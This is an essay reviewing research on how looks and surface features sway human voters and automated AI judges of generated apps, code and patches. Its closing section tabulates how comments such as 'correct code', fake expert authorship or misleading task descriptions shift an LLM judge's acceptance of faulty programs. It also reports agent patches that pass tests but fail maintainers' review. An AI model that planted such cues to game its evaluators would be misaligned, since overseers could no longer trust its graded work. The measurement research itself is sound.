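Kurosu and Kashimura (1995), in *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, tested whether people expect a good-looking machine to be easy to use. At Hitachi's design centre, they asked 26 designers, engineers and secretaries each to arrange the same parts of a cash machine's screen, such as number keys, a cancel key and a display, in the way that seemed best. Then 252 students rated the 26 layouts for beauty and for how easy they looked to use, and the two ratings correlated at 0.59. The students could judge the layouts only by appearance. Tractinsky (2013), who heard Kurosu present the study, recalls that they sat in a classroom and looked at projected slides.

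The students considered more than beauty when judging how easy a layout looked to use. Kurosu and Kashimura also measured seven features that interface designers believed would make the machine easier to use. Most had little association with how easy a layout looked. For grouping the keys by function, for example, the association was only 0.08. But layouts with the number keys arranged as on a telephone looked much easier to use. This association was 0.73, stronger than the one with beauty, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable. *Aesthetics and apparent usability* (Tractinsky, 1997) reported three experiments in Israel that again found very high correlations between beauty and expected ease of use.

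These studies measured what people believed about a machine, not what they wanted from it. Someone who picks the ring-chart app at a glance may want an app that works and wrongly guess that one with such a careful design also saves its entries.

### How well looks predict the rest

The guess is sensible if good-looking programs usually work well. Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent published measurements of both appearance and function in September 2026. They gave 17 models the same 369 requests, which people had typed into Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena, and each model built one app per request. Their automated judge, WebCraftBench, then scored the 6,273 apps.

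WebCraftBench first adds a counter to every statement in an app's JavaScript code to record which parts have run. An agent told to act as a software tester then clicks and types in the app for up to 100 steps, without access to the code or the marking criteria. If three actions in a row run no new code, a second model reads the parts that have not run and suggests what to try next. In a trial on 360 apps, these suggestions raised the median share of functions run per app from 91.9% to 94.3%. The apps that stayed below 70% usually had a fault that would also stop a person, such as an error on the opening page.

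Next, the system merges repeated views of the same page into a map of the app, which shows the actions that lead from one page to another. It then gives three scores:

- **Looks.** The evidence is up to five screenshots. One model lists strengths, another lists defects, and a third checks both lists and gives a score. The third model does this five times, and the system averages the middle three scores.
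- **Usability.** The procedure is the same, but the evidence is the map and the record of what happened when the agent used the app.
- **Requirement alignment.** Another agent checks the app against a list of features, content and visual details that the request called for. There are 5,088 such criteria in all. A feature counts only if the agent finds evidence that it worked in the running app.

The three scores are converted to the same scale, and each counts for one third of the total. A third of the requirement score also concerns appearance, so appearance makes up four ninths of the total. When Liu and colleagues replaced the scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, with one from Google, 130 of the 136 pairs of models kept their order.

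Average looks and average usability correlated at 0.85 across the 17 models, and looks and usability correlated at only 0.36 across individual apps. Models that make better-looking apps tend to make more usable ones, but the looks of a single app are a weak predictor of how well it works. The exceptions among models include GPT-5.6 Sol, which came first for looks but sixth for usability and eighth for meeting requirements, and MiniMax-M3, which was near average for looks but last for usability and meeting requirements. In 21 of the 136 pairs of models, the model with better-looking apps had the lower usability score.

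The correlation for single apps also gives a rough estimate of how common conflict pairs are. If the scores follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the probability that one of two random apps is ahead on looks and the other on usability is arccos(r)/π, or 38% for r = 0.36. The true share is probably lower, because this figure includes differences too small for anyone to notice, and because random errors in the scores make the two qualities seem less related than they are. The estimate also mixes apps made for different requests. Still, it suggests that conflict pairs are common enough that a voter who judges function by looks will often be wrong.

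### After a few minutes' use

People sometimes keep a wrong first impression of a product even after using it. In *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) had 132 engineering students carry out 11 tasks on a simulated cash machine, such as withdrawing money or checking a balance. Each student first rated nine layouts, then used one they had rated high, middling or low for looks. Half the machines had deliberate faults: they paused for an average of nine extra seconds per task, some buttons did not respond to the first press, and one task did not allow a shortcut. Students using the faulty machines took 37.5 seconds per task, compared with 23.5 seconds for the others.

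After using the machines, the students with the best-looking ones rated them easier to use than the other students rated theirs. The faults had no statistically detectable effect on these ratings. The correlation between ratings of looks and ease of use was 0.66 before the students used the machines and 0.71 afterwards. Tractinsky and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People may assume that a designer who got one thing right also got the rest right, an early impression may affect what they notice later, or an attractive screen may put them in a better mood.

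The experiment is good evidence that looks can influence people's opinion of something they have just used, but weaker evidence about conflict pairs. The faults slowed the students down but did not stop them from finishing, whereas the budgeting app's Save button never saves anything. Each student also used only one machine, so nobody could compare a slow one with a fast one. With about 20 students in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the faults.

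Later experiments gave mixed results. Monk and Lelos painted can openers to make them more or less attractive without changing the mechanism. Students and older people generally rated the more beautiful ones as more usable. Sonderegger and Sauer found the same with their two simulated phones. But Tuch and colleagues found no such effect in their online shop. Instead, bad usability lowered people's ratings of the shop's looks. They suggest frustration was the reason.

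The size of the faults may explain the difference, as Tuch and colleagues suggest. The cash machines were annoyingly slow, but people may expect that, whereas the bad version of the shop was much harder to use. If so, looks influence people's opinion of how well a product works until they meet a fault that is hard to ignore. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. If it is correct, people who never discover the faulty Save button in the ring-chart budgeting app will think the app works better than it does, and people who lose a month of entries may even stop finding it attractive.

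### How long voters try a program

Using a program for a few minutes can correct a wrong guess only if the user comes across the fault, and many people who test generated programs spend much less time than that. *BigCodeArena* collected 14,123 conversations in five months from February 2025, and recorded what users did with the programs that ran on its site. In 5,557 recorded sessions, 72% of users finished within 30 seconds, and only 5.5% continued for more than two minutes. They clicked about six times on average in the three most common types of program. Users have little time in 30 seconds to check, for example, whether a budgeting app has kept their entries.

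To check whether such short sessions produced careless votes, the researchers had two programmers with more than five years' experience repeat the comparisons behind 470 of the site's 4,731 usable votes. Each expert ran all the code and tried the results without seeing the original votes, and had up to ten minutes to choose. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time (kappa 0.61) and the other 86.0% (kappa 0.72). The two experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time (kappa 0.67), so they disagreed with the original votes about as often as they disagreed with each other, despite having more time and skill than the original voters.

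This is a closer match than Li and colleagues found when their experts re-judged WebDev Arena votes, perhaps partly because of how the votes were selected. *BigCodeArena* counted a vote only if the user had exchanged at least two messages with the models and the code had run. Some of its votes came from 15 volunteers with detailed guidelines. Casual visitors who click on a sample request and vote immediately may be less reliable.

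The remaining disagreements were mostly about pairs in which both programs ran successfully but handled inputs, error messages or the order of steps differently. These disagreements were about function, and an expert's choice depended on which differences he or she came across while trying the programs. High agreement does not rule out a shared preference for attractive programs, or a fault that the voter and both experts missed. The researchers did not report results for conflict pairs separately, so we cannot tell how often either happened.

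One recorded session suggests how looks and function may affect a user's choice. A user asked for an app to plan events and track replies, then tested its main function by creating an event with a date and time, a video link and a placeholder name. After this test, the user complained that the interface was "very boring looking" and asked for emojis, graphics and exciting colours.

If many voters behave like this, they put function first and use looks to choose between apps that both seem to work. In conflict pairs, they would favour polish when the faults are hidden and function when the faults are obvious. An average over all conflict pairs would combine the two cases, and would depend mostly on how well hidden the faults were.

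### Looks, ease and trust as separate questions

In December 2025, Ortiz and colleagues asked about looks, ease of use and trust separately, whereas a single vote combines everything a person noticed about two apps. They gave 96 requests to Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio, which build apps from written descriptions. The requests ranged from a simple pill reminder to a platform for managing chronic illness, and covered fields such as healthcare, law and education.

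Participants came from an online survey panel and needed no technical background. Each one used the first app to carry out a task, such as adding a medicine to be taken at 9 a.m., and rated how easy that was. After doing the same with the second app, they saw the two side by side and answered the four comparison questions in the table below. The researchers excluded people who rushed or who failed a test question that compared Wikipedia with a page that did not load, leaving 205 participants and 1,986 comparisons. The results below come from the 1,071 comparisons in which both apps had appeared on the screen.

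| | More appealing | More suitable style | Easier to use | More trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebase Studio wins | 45.5% | 45.1% | 42.5% | 41.2% |
| Bolt wins | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| Replit wins | 28.9% | 28.9% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| No preference (calculated from the win rates) | 27% | 29% | 34% | 39% |

Each win rate is a share of the comparisons that included that service, and the last row is a share of all comparisons. People had no preference about trust much more often than about looks. That makes sense because a person can see an app's style during one short task but learns very little about whether the app deserves trust.

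The three services finished in the same order on every question, so these results show no trade-off between looks and reliability. Ortiz and colleagues conclude that a service does not have to give up one quality to get another. They also describe a persistent gap between visual polish and functional reliability, but the win rates are poor evidence for it. Ease of use and trust were participants' impressions, and nobody tested whether the apps did everything the requests asked for. The study also reports averages for each service, and WebCraftBench's scores suggest that averages can hide conflicts between looks and usability in individual apps.

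The table also omits the worst failures. Nearly half of the comparisons were excluded because at least one app did not appear. Firebase Studio won most often on trust, yet participants could see its apps only 68.2% of the time, about as often as Replit's (68.4%) and Bolt's (64.8%). The win rates show which service people trusted when both apps loaded, but not whether they would forgive an attractive app for failing to load.

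One result looks like an effect of appearance. Directly after the task, participants rated Firebase Studio's apps slightly harder to use than Bolt's (3.68 against 3.81 out of 5), but when they saw the apps side by side, they more often called Firebase Studio's easier. Perhaps the better-looking app seemed easier once both were in view. Ortiz and colleagues suggest instead that people find it hard to rate an app on its own and notice real differences only when they compare. The two sets of ratings also cover different apps, because a participant could rate an app alone even if its rival failed to appear. The researchers released all 288 apps, so someone could test how well each one works and see which explanation fits better.

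*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) collected 4,075 votes from 194 designers, web developers, researchers and others with professional experience of interfaces. The voters compared websites and apps that ten AI services had made from 30 written briefs. They had to view each page in full, did not know which service had made it, and could not declare a tie. They answered the question "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?"

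Jung and colleagues say that the benchmark isolates visual craft, meaning layout, typography, colour and hierarchy. The question voters answered is broader, since few professionals would deliver a site with a menu that does not open. When the researchers explain why some services did better, they cite working controls and fewer broken states as well as distinctive typography and good images. However, they allowed each service extra attempts and repairs until its page displayed, so no voter was shown a blank page. The votes are best read as a judgement of design among sites that at least load.

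The service Orchids won 67.5% of its comparisons, while Replit came last with 38.9%. Jung and colleagues noticed that the weaker services tended to reuse blue buttons and grids of cards across sites. Someone who sees only one of these sites may find it attractive, but a professional may recognise a template. Jung and colleagues cite research showing that experts' taste only moderately matches the public's. Bolt did better than Replit with these professionals, as it did with the survey panel, but two services are too few to show that the groups share a taste.

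### The Sudoku app that crashed

The clearest recorded case of people choosing polish over function comes from the test of WebCraftBench against human votes. Liu and colleagues took 200 votes from their company's internal site, 197 of which compared two valid apps. Six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those they considered irresponsible, and two more people checked a random fifth of the results. WebCraftBench's total score agreed with the corrected vote in 168 of the 197 pairs (85.3%).

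The corrections make the 85.3% figure harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues do not report how many votes the annotators changed or how often they agreed with one another, so there is no rate of human agreement to compare it with. The corrected votes may also understate how much people value visual appeal, since annotators may have reversed votes for attractive but broken apps that they considered irresponsible.

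The 85.3% is also weak evidence of what the voters valued, because the study does not report how well each of WebCraftBench's three scores predicts the votes by itself. The system's ranking of models resembles Code Arena's, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but this is weak evidence too, because looks and usability are so closely related across models that a ranking based on either alone might also resemble Code Arena's.

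Most of the 29 disagreements were about apps with nearly equal scores. Agreement was 73.8% in the 65 closest pairs. In the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, the voters' choice differed from WebCraftBench's scores only once, for the two Sudoku apps mentioned earlier. The voter chose the polished one, which crashed when the user entered the game. WebCraftBench scored the sparse one with a working puzzle higher, even though appearance makes up almost half of the total score.

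Liu and colleagues warn that the vote alone does not explain the choice. The rater may have admired the opening page and never started a game, which would make the vote another wrong guess based on a first glance. Or the rater may have seen the crash and still preferred the polished app as a draft, reasoning that a model can fix a crash more easily than a dull design. A simple mistake is less likely, because the choice remained after the annotators' review.

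The Sudoku vote shows that people sometimes choose a good-looking program that does not work, but it cannot show how often. Liu and colleagues looked closely at this pair because the rater and the system disagreed. Any raters who rejected a polished app that crashed agreed with the system, so nobody had a reason to describe their choices. We would need to know how many of the 50 pairs set a polished but broken program against a plainer one that worked. If there were two, half of the raters who faced that choice preferred polish, but if there were ten, only one in ten did.

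None of these studies recorded whether people chose an attractive program over a plain, working one when they knew the attractive one was faulty. The claim that people value appearance more than function therefore has little direct support. There is much better evidence that a program's appearance affects how well people think it works, and that many people vote before they could have found out whether they were right.

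### Months of use

No published study seems to have followed people who chose a generated app and then depended on it. Tractinsky and colleagues say their results show only a short-term influence of looks, but they cite earlier research in which people's first impressions of a system's ease of use correlated with their satisfaction with its interface four months later. First impressions may therefore last, but a system that seemed easy to use at first may really have been easy to use, so the correlation does not show that good looks can make up for months of faults.

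Long use gives a fault more chances to appear. Suppose a budgeting app has a fault that loses entries, and each session has a 10% chance of revealing it. A voter who tries the app once has a 90% chance of missing the fault, while someone who uses it once a day for 30 days has a 96% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9³⁰). If people react as they did in the online shop, many of those who voted for the attractive app would regret their choice within a month.

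Visual appeal may also matter more over months of use than in a short trial. A budgeting app is useful only if people open it regularly, and someone who enjoys looking at the ring chart may record expenses that someone using the grey table would not. Two apps that both save data could then differ in value because of their looks alone. A study of long-term use would have to count how often people open each app as well as how often it fails. It would still reveal nothing about the state of the code until someone asked for a change, such as adding a second currency.

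## What developers prefer in code, and where judges differ

Someone who can read a budgeting app's code can form an opinion, before the need arises, about how hard it will be to add a second currency. Researchers have recorded which pieces of generated code developers choose, and have asked automated judges to choose between the same pieces. For short pieces of code, several judges gave function more weight than developers did, which is evidence against the idea that judges generally neglect it.

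### Choices made in the editor

Some of the best records of developers' choices come from an add-on for the code editor VS Code, described in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). As a developer types, the add-on suggests two continuations from different models, one above the other in random order. Inserting one counts as a vote for it, and a developer who likes neither keeps typing. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

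Unlike a vote on Code Arena, this choice puts the code into a file that the developer is working on. Developers still took a median of only seven seconds to vote, which is enough time to read a few lines but not to run them. The add-on made nearly 400 suggestions for every vote, so the votes cover only the rare occasions when a developer wanted one of the two options.

The resulting model ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding questions, but no more than 0.1 with rankings from three test-based benchmarks. Developers may therefore want things from code that tests don't measure. The evidence is weak, because each comparison covers at most ten models, and with ten models even 0.62 falls just short of statistical significance. The tasks also differ, since benchmarks often use algorithm puzzles, which made up only 18% of the developers' work. When the researchers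 compared votes on such puzzles with votes on ordinary application code, 31% of the win rates between models changed substantially, compared with only 7% when they compared Python with other languages.

### How TRACE compares judges with people

Mittal and colleagues used some of these votes to find out what judges and people care about. Their method, TRACE (Tool for Rubric Analysis in Code Evaluation), uses about 500 human choices in each of three settings:

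- **Completion.** Developers chose between two continuations in Copilot Arena.
- **Chat.** Visitors to Chatbot Arena chose between two answers to a coding request.
- **Editing.** Developers highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two edited versions.

Paired completions differed by a median of five lines, paired edits by nine, and the code in paired chat answers by 123.

First, 13 judges chose between the same pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Seven were general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four were trained specifically to judge, and two were reward models. All date from 2025 or earlier.

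To list the qualities on which the code might differ, the researchers then had GPT-4o describe the differences within 90 pairs from each setting and asked three engineers to explain their preferences on 30 pairs from each. A model merged the two sets of descriptions into a rubric of ten items per setting. One item for completions is "functional and logical alignment", which means the code matches the expected behaviour. Another is "explicitness and clarity", on which code that calls a variable "user_count" does better than code that calls it "uc".

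Finally, GPT-5.1 decided which piece of code in each pair was better on each item, if either was. Mittal and colleagues fitted one logistic regression to the people's choices and another to each judge's. With the signs arranged for easier reading, the formula is:

P(first piece wins) = σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀)

Each s is 1 if the first piece is better on that item, −1 if the second is better, and 0 if neither is. Each β is the weight that the people or the judge gives to the item. If a judge's β for clarity is lower than the people's, clarity affects the judge's choices less than theirs.

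### More weight on function, less on clarity

Mittal and colleagues report that even the best judge in each setting was only 6 to 18 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. These figures exclude every pair on which the judge changed its verdict when the pair's order was reversed.

| Setting | Best judge | Agreement with people when its verdict was steady | Share of pairs with a steady verdict (calculated) |
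|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 82% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 57% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 (70B) | 67.4% | 36% |

The best judge of chat answers thus gave a usable verdict on only about a third of the pairs. If a changed verdict counts as a failure, GPT-5 mini scored highest in chat, at 57.6%.

For completions, four judges gave detectably more weight to functional alignment than people did, and five gave less weight to clarity. GPT-5's β differed from people's by +0.57 for functional alignment and −0.50 for clarity. If people were evenly split between two completions that differed only in functional alignment, GPT-5 would choose the one with the better mark about 64% of the time. If people were evenly split between two that differed only in clarity, it would choose the clearer one about 38% of the time.

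In chat, four judges, again including GPT-5, gave more weight than people did to explanations of the code. Mittal and colleagues conclude that judges prefer longer explanations and people prefer shorter ones, even though the judges were told to ignore length. Three judges gave less weight than people did to details specific to the user's problem. The editing results were less consistent. Two judges gave clarity less weight than people did, and one gave it more.

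The completion results are evidence against the idea that judges generally neglect function. They don't show that a judge would mark down a good-looking app with a broken Save button, because a completion has no visual design. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may be harder for a judge to check than function because it can depend on a team's conventions, which only the developer knows. An explanation in a chat answer is more like visual polish, since it can make code seem better without changing what the code does. GPT-5 therefore overvalued function in completions and something like presentation in chat, which supports the view that the bias has no fixed direction.

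The judges' instructions may partly explain why they and the developers preferred different completions. The researchers told the judges to choose the completion that fitted the code before and after it, and to consider relevance, accuracy and style. The developers had no such instructions and took the code they wanted.

### The stockSpan completions

One pair of completions shows what "function" and "clarity" mean in these results. The developer was writing a method called stockSpan, which takes a list of daily share prices and counts, for each day, how many consecutive days ending with that day had a price no higher than that day's. For prices of 60, 70, 65 and 75, the answers are 1, 2, 1 and 4.

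The first completion starts with an empty stack, a list for tracking earlier days, and loops over every day, including the first. The second sets the first day's answer to 1 and starts its loop on the second day. The developer chose the second completion. Of the eight judges whose verdict did not depend on the order of the completions, five chose the first completion.

GPT-5.1 marked the second completion as clearer because it states the starting case explicitly. It marked the first as better on functional alignment because the second adds a special case and strays from "the minimal functional pattern". That objection is about style, since handling the first day separately doesn't make an answer wrong. The published example shortens the code too much for a reader to test it.

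A judge that "overweights function" in TRACE may therefore be favouring compact code. Mittal and colleagues did not run the completions, so we don't know how often the one GPT-5.1 marked higher for function worked better. GPT-5.1 might also favour the same kinds of code as other models. Its marks would then predict the judges' choices better than they predict people's, and the judges would appear to give function more weight than people do, even if they were no better at recognising it.

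### How firm the TRACE results are

People probably choose less consistently than judges do, and randomness in their choices pulls every β towards zero. People who valued function as much as the judges did, but chose less consistently, would appear to value it less, which could explain some of the difference in the weights on function. It can't explain why judges gave clarity less weight than people did, because randomness would also shrink people's weight on clarity.

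Chance could explain some of the smaller differences. Mittal and colleagues found 35 detectable differences in 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 rubric items). About 20 would appear by chance if judges and people had the same weights, and probably more, because the test treats the people's weights as exact even though they come from only 500 choices. The nine differences in function and clarity for completions look more convincing because they all point the same way within each item. But every judge is compared with the same human weights, so one error in the people's weight for clarity would affect every judge's result.

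The researchers also kept only the completion pairs in which the developer accepted the second suggestion, because some people may insert the first without looking at the other. This should remove careless votes, but the developers who remain may have had a particular reason to pass over the first suggestion.

The human ceiling is even less certain, because it comes from only 30 examples per setting. The annotators' majority choice matched the original user's on 83.3% of completions, 70.0% of chat answers and 66.7% of edits. The 95% range for completions runs from about 66% to 93%, which includes the best judge's 68%. The range for edits runs from about 49% to 81%, so people may have agreed on edits little more often than chance, in which case a judge couldn't do much better than chance at predicting their choices.

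### Correct code that follows instructions

Developers often say how code should be written as well as what it should do. *SWE-IF*, first published as *Vibe Checker*, tests whether following such instructions helps explain which code people prefer. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues wrote 30 instructions that a program can check, such as keeping every line under 80 characters, using no more than two branches in a function, and documenting the code in a particular format. Most of the checks use a linter, a tool that looks for breaches of coding rules without running the code.

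The researchers added five of these instructions to each task in two existing benchmarks, one of 1,140 practical programming tasks and one of 1,055 contest problems, and tested 31 models. Even the best model followed all five on only 46.75% of the practical tasks and 40.95% of the contest problems when it received them together. Adding the five instructions also reduced the average share of correct programs by about 6% of its original value on each benchmark, although none of them changed what the programs were supposed to do.

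To compare these results with human preference, the researchers used Arena's ratings for coding questions from 18 September 2025, which summarise more than 800,000 votes on chat answers. They combined two scores for each model:

combined score = α × (instruction-following) + (1 − α) × (correctness)

Correctness is the share of original tasks solved, and instruction-following is the share of tasks on which the model followed a single added instruction. The combined score correlated with the votes more strongly than either score alone. On practical tasks, the best α was 0.4 for Pearson correlation and 0.7 for rank correlation. Instruction-following alone had a rank correlation with the votes more than 0.1 higher than correctness alone. On contest problems, correctness alone did better.

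The large difference between 0.4 and 0.7 means that the data don't determine the weight well. An α of 0.4 also doesn't mean that instruction-following is 40% of what people want, because the weight depends on how widely each score varies between models. The combined score has a built-in advantage because setting α to 0 or 1 gives one of the separate scores, so the best combination can never do worse than either.

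*SWE-IF* lists full scores and ratings for seven leading models. Calculated from these, the correlation with the ratings is 0.10 for correctness on practical tasks and 0.46 for instruction-following. Combining the two scores with α = 0.4 gives 0.28, which is lower than for instruction-following alone. Seven models are too few to contradict the result for all 31, but they suggest that it may depend heavily on including weaker models.

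The voters had not asked the models to follow these 30 rules, and many probably never counted the branches in a function. Models that follow coding rules well may simply be better at following any request. The result is still useful for choosing benchmarks, since it suggests that correctness tests miss something that correlates with human preference. It is much weaker evidence that people will give up correctness for tidy code.

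### When developers would have to work on the code

A better question about maintainability is which program a developer would rather take over. Szych and Schwerk (2026) asked this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* about three versions of a university programming project. The program had to compare the DNA of several species, build a family tree from the similarities and group related species. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each attempted the project three times, following the same 14 prompts.

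The researchers fixed errors that stopped a program from running, then applied seven tests. They chose one version from each model for developers to review. The developers rated statements about the code's names, comments and structure and how easily they could change it, then chose the version they would prefer to work on.

| Reviewed version | Tests passed (of 7) | Developers who would choose it (of 10) |
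|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6 |

Szych and Schwerk emphasise that more developers chose Claude's code although DeepSeek's passed more tests. With only ten respondents, a six-to-four split could easily be chance, and they call their results exploratory. The rejection of GPT-4.1's code is more striking, because that code passed twice as many tests as Claude's. Reviewers complained about its poor comments, chaotic structure and fixed values that users should be able to change.

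The reviewers could read the code they were judging, but the study doesn't report whether they were told its test scores. They may have expected well-organised code to be more correct, or thought its errors would be easier to repair.

SonarQube, a tool that automatically searches code for known problems, missed what the reviewers disliked and gave all nine programs its top grade for maintainability. Such tools find unused variables and risky patterns, but they may not flag a misleading comment or a confusing arrangement of files.

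### Code that grows with each request

Reviews measure how hard a developer expects a change to be, while *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to code when the changes are made. Agents worked on 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent received a new request and had to extend its own earlier program without access to the conversation that had produced it. Hidden tests checked the program's behaviour, but the agent decided how to organise the code.

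One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later requests add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic corrections, then three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout its first version has to rewrite much of that code. But the first version may still pass every test, and a person voting on it would have no reason to mark it down.

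The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity has collected in a few large functions. The calculation starts from a function's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through it and rises with every "if" or loop:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

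erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

A function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each, their total mass is also 200, and erosion is 0.5. If the agent then adds every new feature to the large function until it has a complexity of 40 and 225 lines, its mass rises to 600 and erosion rises to 0.75.

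Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 human Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the human projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the human projects. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, but more slowly.

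The comparison of speeds isn't quite fair, because each stage of the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a recorded change to a human project may correct a single line. The difference in levels is harder to dismiss, since it held for both hobby projects and famous ones.

Neither measure includes anyone's opinion of the code, and it is unclear how much the decline hurts. The share of core tests that agents passed fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, but later requests may simply have been harder. The researchers also tried a prompt that told agents to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code. With GPT-5.5, the most successful model in the study, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The share of stages at which the agent passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, which suggests that erosion was not the main obstacle to later changes. Tidier code may help only after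 more changes than these problems contain, or only when a person has to make them. The extra instructions may also have distracted the agent from the task, as the coding rules in *SWE-IF* seem to have done.

### Patches that pass the tests

Maintainers decide which changes enter a shared project and then have to maintain the resulting code, so they have the strongest reason of any developers to care about maintainability. When a contributor sends them a patch (a proposed set of changes to the code), they accept or "merge" it, reject it, or ask for improvements. Several studies have compared these decisions with test results.

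METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, began with a small comparison, described in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its patches passed the tests that human developers had written for those tasks 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

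Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other problems with code quality. One also had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would take 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task. These are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

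In a larger study, METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a model has solved a real problem in a project.

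The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the maximum and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower under maintainers' review than on the benchmark's tests.

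Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the original problem, so maintainers and tests disagree about correctness as well as style. The share of acceptable patches was barely higher for Claude Opus 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches failed only on quality. A test-based benchmark would show this as a large improvement.

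The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Better instructions might fix many of the faults. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

Tests can also be stricter than maintainers. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real patches may be too narrow, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution rather than every valid one. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. False failures seem to have been rare in these projects, but the sample is too small to rule them out elsewhere.

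### How much a merge proves

Decisions to merge code in real projects are less careful than METR's reviews. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared patches meant to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the patches by agents and 65% of those by people, and the two groups did not differ significantly on three simple measures of code size and complexity. But the median time to merge was about two minutes for agent patches, which is hardly enough to find out whether a program has become faster, and more than two and a half hours for human ones.

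Many merged fixes had probably not been checked properly. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 performance fixes that coding agents had written and maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their own tests didn't cover. A maintainer who merges such a fix is trusting its description, just as a voter who never reloads the budgeting app is trusting that the Save button works.

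METR's reviews are therefore a better standard for judges than ordinary merges, but METR did not have an automated judge review the same patches in either study. Such a comparison would test whether the completion results from TRACE hold for larger pieces of work. If judges accepted the patches that maintainers rejected only for quality, they would again be giving too little weight to the needs of people who have to change the code later. If they also accepted the patches that broke other code, they would be missing functional failures as well.

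## Which surface features sway judges that read code

A judge that reads only the budgeting app's code doesn't see the ring chart, but it does see the code's names, comments and formatting. These don't affect whether the app saves an entry, so researchers can change one of them and ask the judge again whether the program is correct. If the verdict changes, the judge was responding to something other than what the program does.

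This test needs no human votes, because researchers already know whether each program is correct. A program that loses entries will still lose them after someone renames its variables. The test needs faulty programs as well as correct ones. If a comment makes a judge more likely to approve any program, the judge's accuracy on correct programs will rise, and researchers who tested only those would mistake the bias for an improvement. The test also needs many programs, because some judges change their verdicts even when given identical input.

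This reasoning applies only to verdicts on correctness. Names and comments do affect maintainability, so a judge asked which version is easier to change can rightly prefer the one with better names. Developers may also like comments. In one pair of edits that Mittal and colleagues describe, the developer preferred the version with more comments and the judges preferred the one with fewer. The test also doesn't show whether people share a bias, since a comment that misleads a judge might also mislead a hurried reviewer.

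### Six ways to alter a program

Moon and colleagues started from programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests. In each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took one correct program and one that gave wrong answers for each of 200 problems, 2,000 programs in all. They removed every comment and altered each program in six ways. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and each reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. The table gives GPT-4o's results for Python, with the last column calculated from its accuracy on faulty programs.

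| Alteration | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Self-declared correctness: a comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Authority: a comment implying that an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Reverse authority: a comment implying that a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Misleading task: comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
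| Variable change: random names of 24 letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Illusory complexity: a function that the program never uses | 77.7% | 32.8% |

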